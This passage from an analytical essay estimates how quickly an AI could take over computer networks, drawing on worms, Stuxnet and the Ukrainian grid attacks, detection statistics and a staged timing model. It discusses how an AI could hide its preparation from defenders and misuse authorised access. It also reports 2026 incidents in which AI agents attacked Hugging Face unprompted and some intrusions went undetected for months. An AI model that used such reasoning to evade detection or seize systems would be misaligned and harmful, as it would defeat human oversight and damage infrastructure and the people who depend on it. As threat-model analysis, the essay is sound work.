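An AI might also use many unknown flaws at once, whereas Slammer depended on one. If an AI had 20 exploits that each worked on a random 5 percent of hosts, at least one would work on 64 percent of hosts (1 − 0.95^20). Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto team that built an AI-driven worm, says in eNCA's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026) that defenders have to anticipate every weakness a device might have, including mistakes such as a reused password. An AI-driven worm can also attack machines that no human would bother with, such as a coffee shop's computer, and use them to reach better targets.

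Criminals using AI took about three hours to gain full control of one company's cloud systems. At that pace, 1,000 copies of an AI working in parallel could try this on 8,000 companies a day. The AI might be able to rent computers to run on instead of stealing them. Air and colleagues put the cost of renting a GPU for one of their smaller models at $1 to $2 an hour, so 1,000 copies would cost $24,000 to $48,000 a day. The most capable models need far more hardware, though.

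Some AI agents would not have to break in at all, because companies give them passwords and permission to run commands.

Papernot stresses that a human still launches the agent. Humans also launched the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but nobody had told those agents to attack it. Whether an AI would try to seize networks is a separate question from how fast it could, and the rest of this section assumes that it tries.

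### Fast worms and slow agents

Premise 1 is true of infection. Slammer and NotPetya both spread too fast for people to intervene, although WannaCry spread slowly enough for one researcher to limit it.

Premise 2 has a problem, because attackers that adapt spread more slowly than the fastest worms. Air and colleagues put the time to produce each copy of an AI agent at 30 to 60 minutes, while the number of machines infected by the Slammer worm doubled in under ten seconds.

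An AI could both adapt and spread fast if it did the adapting first. It could spend weeks finding flaws and writing exploits, then put the exploits into a small conventional worm. Premise 2 would then hold, although the worm could not adapt after release.

### How soon would somebody notice?

Sceptics point out that a spreading AI is conspicuous. Air and colleagues list the signs, including huge file transfers, unusual GPU use and network scanning. Defenders might miss these, they explain, because their agents moved the model in several ways and companies that work with AI routinely transfer large models. They also argue that agents would copy themselves faster than staff could find them, given that the median intrusion goes unnoticed for 10 days (14 in Mandiant's latest figures).

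The median time to notice one intrusion is misleading for a worm, because each copy gives defenders another chance to find it. Suppose each copy is in a different organisation, and each organisation would take a median of 14 days to notice it, with the same chance of noticing it each day. If the number of copies doubles every 2.2 hours, as it would with a 33 percent success rate and 54 minutes per attempt, there is an even chance that somebody finds one within about 15 hours, when there are roughly 107 copies.

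Finding one copy doesn't stop the others. If defenders took another day to understand it and warn everyone else, the worm could grow to about 200,000 copies, provided it never ran short of suitable hosts.

### Hosts and networks out of reach

An AI that runs its model on the machines it infects would probably run short of suitable ones. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is likely to be finding GPU servers that are both reachable and vulnerable. An AI that runs its model elsewhere avoids this problem, but it needs a working connection to each infected machine.

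An isolated network lacks that connection, so an AI would have to plan the whole attack in advance or get a copy of itself inside, and industrial equipment usually can't run a large model. But isolation is often weaker than it looks. At the Ukrainian electricity companies that hackers attacked in 2015, a remote-access service linked the office network to the control network and apparently required only a password, according to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016).

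So premise 3 is doubtful for an AI that has to copy itself to every host, and more plausible for one that sends out small programs. Even then, different kinds of systems need different attacks, and each takes time to prepare.

### What Stuxnet needed besides spreading

Premise 4, that infection brings control, is roughly true of ordinary computers. An attacker who only wants computing power can use most of the machines in a botnet such as Conficker's in much the same way. But the premise is false for a system that matters because of the equipment connected to it. The best evidence for this comes from attacks on physical systems.

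Stuxnet was malware that sabotaged the Iranian uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant used thousands of centrifuges, which separate uranium gas by spinning it very fast. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, divides an attack like this into three layers:

- **Ordinary computers and networks**, through which the malware spreads.
- **Industrial controllers**, which the malware manipulates so that they give the equipment harmful instructions.
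- **The equipment itself**, which breaks if the instructions exploit a physical weakness. At Natanz this was the centrifuges' fragile rotors.

A worm's speed helps attackers only with the ordinary computers. The attackers behind Stuxnet also had to understand an unusual protection system that Iran had built because its centrifuges kept failing. The system let the plant keep running while staff replaced broken ones. The early version of Stuxnet took over controllers that could each manage up to 984 centrifuges, and the plant's own program then ran only when the malware allowed it. This gave the attackers full control, but it worked only on controllers set up as they expected.

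Stuxnet's suspected damage to centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant came years after an early version of the worm appeared. According to Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5*, that version may have been operating as early as November 2005, and somebody submitted a sample to a malware-scanning service in November 2007. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than its usual rate of breakage would explain. Langner cautions that the plant's problems in 2009 could have had another cause.

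The Institute for Science and International Security (2010) judged that Stuxnet failed if it was meant to destroy every centrifuge at the plant, but may have succeeded for a while if it was meant to break some of them and stay hidden.

Later versions of Stuxnet spread more aggressively, which eventually exposed the operation. A Belarusian antivirus company discovered the worm in June 2010 on computers far from Natanz. The Langner Group's *Langner's final Stuxnet analysis comes with surprises* (2013) says that nobody would have discovered the stealthier early version without the cruder later one.

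Other attackers might not need that many years. Langner thinks similar attacks don't require a state's resources, and that the method behind Stuxnet could be taught in schools and "ultimately be implemented in algorithms". If so, an AI might do the same work much faster, although it would still need accurate information about the plant.

### Two blackouts in Ukraine

At about 3:30 p.m. on 23 December 2015, operators at a Ukrainian electricity company saw the cursors on their screens move by themselves and open circuit breakers. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) describes how the attackers hit three companies within about half an hour. They disconnected more than 50 substations and cut power to about 225,000 customers.

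The laboratory thinks the attackers probably first got in through malicious emails in May 2014, 575 days before the half-hour strike. SANS and E-ISAC say only that weaknesses in the companies' security would have let the attackers stay for six months or more. Preparation therefore took between 9,000 and 28,000 times as long as the strike.

The attackers cut the power by operating the companies' own controls. Malware helped them get in and delayed repairs, but it did not cause the blackout. SANS and E-ISAC considered long reconnaissance the attackers' strongest capability, ahead of their tools. In *The Subversive Trilemma*, Maschmeyer (2021) estimates that Sandworm, the group behind NotPetya, spent five months getting to the control systems and another 14 learning to operate them.

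The work itself may have taken much less than those 14 months. The group might have been ready by summer and waited for winter. An AI could also do some of the work faster, since manufacturers had published lists of the equipment online. Learning how the operators behaved on an ordinary day would be harder to speed up.

The attackers controlled the breakers only briefly. Engineers drove to the substations and restored power by hand within six hours. The attackers had also destroyed the devices that let the control rooms operate the breakers remotely, so the companies still had to work the substations manually more than two months later. Destroying the devices presumably locked the attackers out as well, which means that they, like the attackers behind NotPetya, gave up control to do more damage.

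A year later, Sandworm attacked a substation near Kyiv with software that could operate the equipment largely by itself. *Anatomy of an attack* (2018) describes it as the first malware to target an electric grid. At 11:53 p.m. on 17 December 2016, the malware cut off 202.9 megawatts, which Maschmeyer estimates was enough for about 600,000 Ukrainian households. Staff switched to manual control and restored all power in 75 minutes.

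Dragos, an industrial security company, concluded that the attackers intended the blackout as a first step and also tried to disable protective relays, which disconnect equipment before a fault can damage it. That attempt failed because the software sent its messages to the wrong addresses. A program released in advance could not correct this mistake, but an AI monitoring the attack might have noticed and fixed it within minutes.

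| Attack | Preparation | Strike | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | 4 to 5 years | Not known | Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges |
| Ukraine, 2015 | 6 to 19 months | About 30 minutes for three companies | 6 hours |
| Kyiv, 2016 | 12 months after the 2015 attack, or 31 months from May 2014 | Not given | 75 minutes |

(The recovery times for Ukraine are for restoring electricity, not for repairing the control systems.)

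Both groups of defenders recovered quickly because they could operate the equipment by hand. A grid without manual controls might have stayed without power much longer. Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE* warned that attackers could adapt the 2016 software for other countries, but called defending against it "doable".

### Does speed always cost control?

Maschmeyer thinks these attacks disappointed because cyber operations in general depend on exploiting other people's systems in secret, which forces attackers to trade off speed, the intensity of the effects, and control. Working faster leaves less time to study the target and avoid mistakes. Affecting more systems raises the chance that a victim notices. Better control requires more preparation or fewer targets.

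He tests this on five Russian operations in Ukraine. Hackers spent only about two months preparing to sabotage the election commission's computers in 2014, but they overlooked its backups, and the commission restored service before the vote. NotPetya took six months to prepare and spread far beyond what its creators seem to have intended. Its successor, BadRabbit, took twelve months and stayed under control, but hit only about 200 targets.

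The two grid attacks fit the theory less well. They took the longest to prepare, yet defenders reversed their effects within hours. Maschmeyer attributes this to the attackers attempting more severe effects, which made control harder. That may be right, but a theory with three variables can explain almost any pattern in five cases.

Other writers doubt that the trade-off is so strict. An article in War on the Rocks attributes the slowness of American cyber operations to an organisation designed for patient intelligence work, not to the technology. Healey (2022) argued that Maschmeyer ignored several key factors in concluding that cyber operations have limited use. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that the trade-off applies wherever attackers rely on secret exploitation, and that it makes cyber operations less attractive as the goal becomes more urgent and important.

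The trade-off would probably be weaker for an AI in some respects but not others. It comes partly from a shortage of skilled people, and an AI with thousands of copies could study many targets thoroughly at once. But extra labour doesn't guarantee that an unfamiliar system will respond as the attacker expects. It also doesn't stop victims from noticing, and more victims mean more chances that one will.

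### Four stages, one after another

To gain lasting control of many networks, including some that run physical equipment, an AI would have to obtain exploits, break into a first network, spread to others, and keep control of the systems it reaches, which includes learning to operate them. The table gives a low and a high duration for each stage, taken from measurements of different attacks.

| Stage | Low | High |
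|---|---|---|
| Obtain exploits | 5 days (median from a flaw's publication to its listing as exploited) | 12 months (roughly what NSA analysts spent on EternalBlue) |
| Gain access | 1 hour (fastest example from the 2025 espionage campaign) | 5 months (Sandworm's route to the grid controls) |
| Spread | 10 minutes (Slammer) | 51 days (the estimate for television boxes) |
| Hold | 3 hours (takeover of one company's cloud systems) | 14 months (Sandworm learning to operate the grid) |
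| Total | 5.2 days | 2.7 years |

No real attack has matched either column. The low column combines the fastest times of unrelated attackers and assumes the AI has enough copies to take over every network at once. The high column assumes an AI would need as long as human teams did for everything except spreading.

Let T be the total time and f the share of it that goes on spreading. The other stages take (1 − f)T. If spreading took no time at all, only those stages would be left, so the whole attack would be faster by a factor of

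T / [(1 − f)T] = 1/(1 − f)

Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and it means that a faster worm would barely shorten the attack in either column. In the low column, spreading takes 0.13 percent of the time, so making it instantaneous would speed up the attack by a factor of 1.0013, saving ten minutes in five days. In the high column, spreading takes about 5 percent of the time, and the factor is 1.05.

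Exploits matter far more in the low column, because obtaining them takes up 97 percent of the time. An AI that already had them would need about four hours instead of five days, a 30-fold speedup. Halstead and Righetti have good reason to treat powerful exploits as the main bottleneck for worms, at least where the attacker doesn't need to learn how to run a power grid.

The speed of spreading would matter more if an AI shortened the other stages. If it completed the other three stages in the high column ten times as fast, the total would fall from 2.7 years to under five months. Spreading would then take 35 percent of the time, and making it instantaneous would make the attack about 1.5 times as fast.

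### Stages that overlap

An AI with many copies could work on several stages at once, learning to operate one network while breaking into another and continuing to look for new flaws.

The total is the sum of the stages only if they run one after another. If they all ran at once, the total would be the length of the longest stage. The high column would shrink from 2.7 years to 14 months, the time needed to learn how to operate the systems. The low column would barely change, because finding exploits takes nearly all of its time. With the stages running at once, a faster worm would save no time in either column, because spreading would end before the longest stage did.

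Complete overlap is unrealistic because nobody can study a private network in detail before getting in. An attacker could more plausibly obtain the exploits, gain access, and then spread and learn at the same time. In the high column, this takes 31 months and saves the 51 days of spreading, the same time an instantaneous worm would save.

### Preparation that nobody sees

Both totals count from when the AI begins work, but defenders may not notice anything until much later. Attackers spent months inside the networks of the Ukrainian electricity companies, but the companies had about half an hour between the first breaker opening and the attack on the third company.

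In the low column, if the AI obtains its exploits and first access unseen, defenders see an attack that lasts 3 hours and 10 minutes, of which spreading takes about 5 percent. If the AI has also learned in advance how to hold the systems it will reach, perhaps by practising on the same software or equipment elsewhere, defenders see only the spreading. The share f is then 1, so 1/(1 − f) has no upper limit, and the worm's speed alone determines how long defenders have. Slammer's ten minutes would be the right comparison for this case, which is close to the one Bostrom imagined.

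How likely is it that nobody would notice the preparation? Mandiant's median of 122 days for espionage gives a rough idea. If the risk of detection is the same every day and independent in each network, the chance of staying hidden in n networks for d days is

0.5^(n × d/122)

An AI that needs five days in each of 100 networks has a 6 percent chance of escaping notice in all of them. If it needs one day in each, the chance is 57 percent. Working faster can therefore make an attack easier to hide, which weighs against Maschmeyer's trade-off, although hurrying may also raise the daily risk. Reaching more networks makes an attack harder to hide, as he argues. With 1,000 networks and one day in each, the chance of escaping notice falls to about 0.3 percent.

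Somebody also has to act on the discovery. By the same formula, the attackers in Ukraine had only a 4 percent chance of going undetected for 575 days in even one network. Maschmeyer reports that all the affected companies did discover the intrusion months before the blackout, but none reported it or acted on it.

An AI agent that a company has already given access to its network could be much harder to spot, because logging in and running commands is its job. If that made the median time to detection ten times as long, an AI preparing for five days in each of 100 networks would have a 75 percent chance of going unnoticed. The factor of ten is a guess, because nobody has measured how long companies take to notice an authorised agent misusing its access.

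The 2026 incidents come closest to such a measurement. Hugging Face detected OpenAI's agents within two to five days, but at least one of the intrusions by Anthropic's models went unnoticed for three to four months. An AI that already had its exploits and could match the other figures in the low column would need about four hours.
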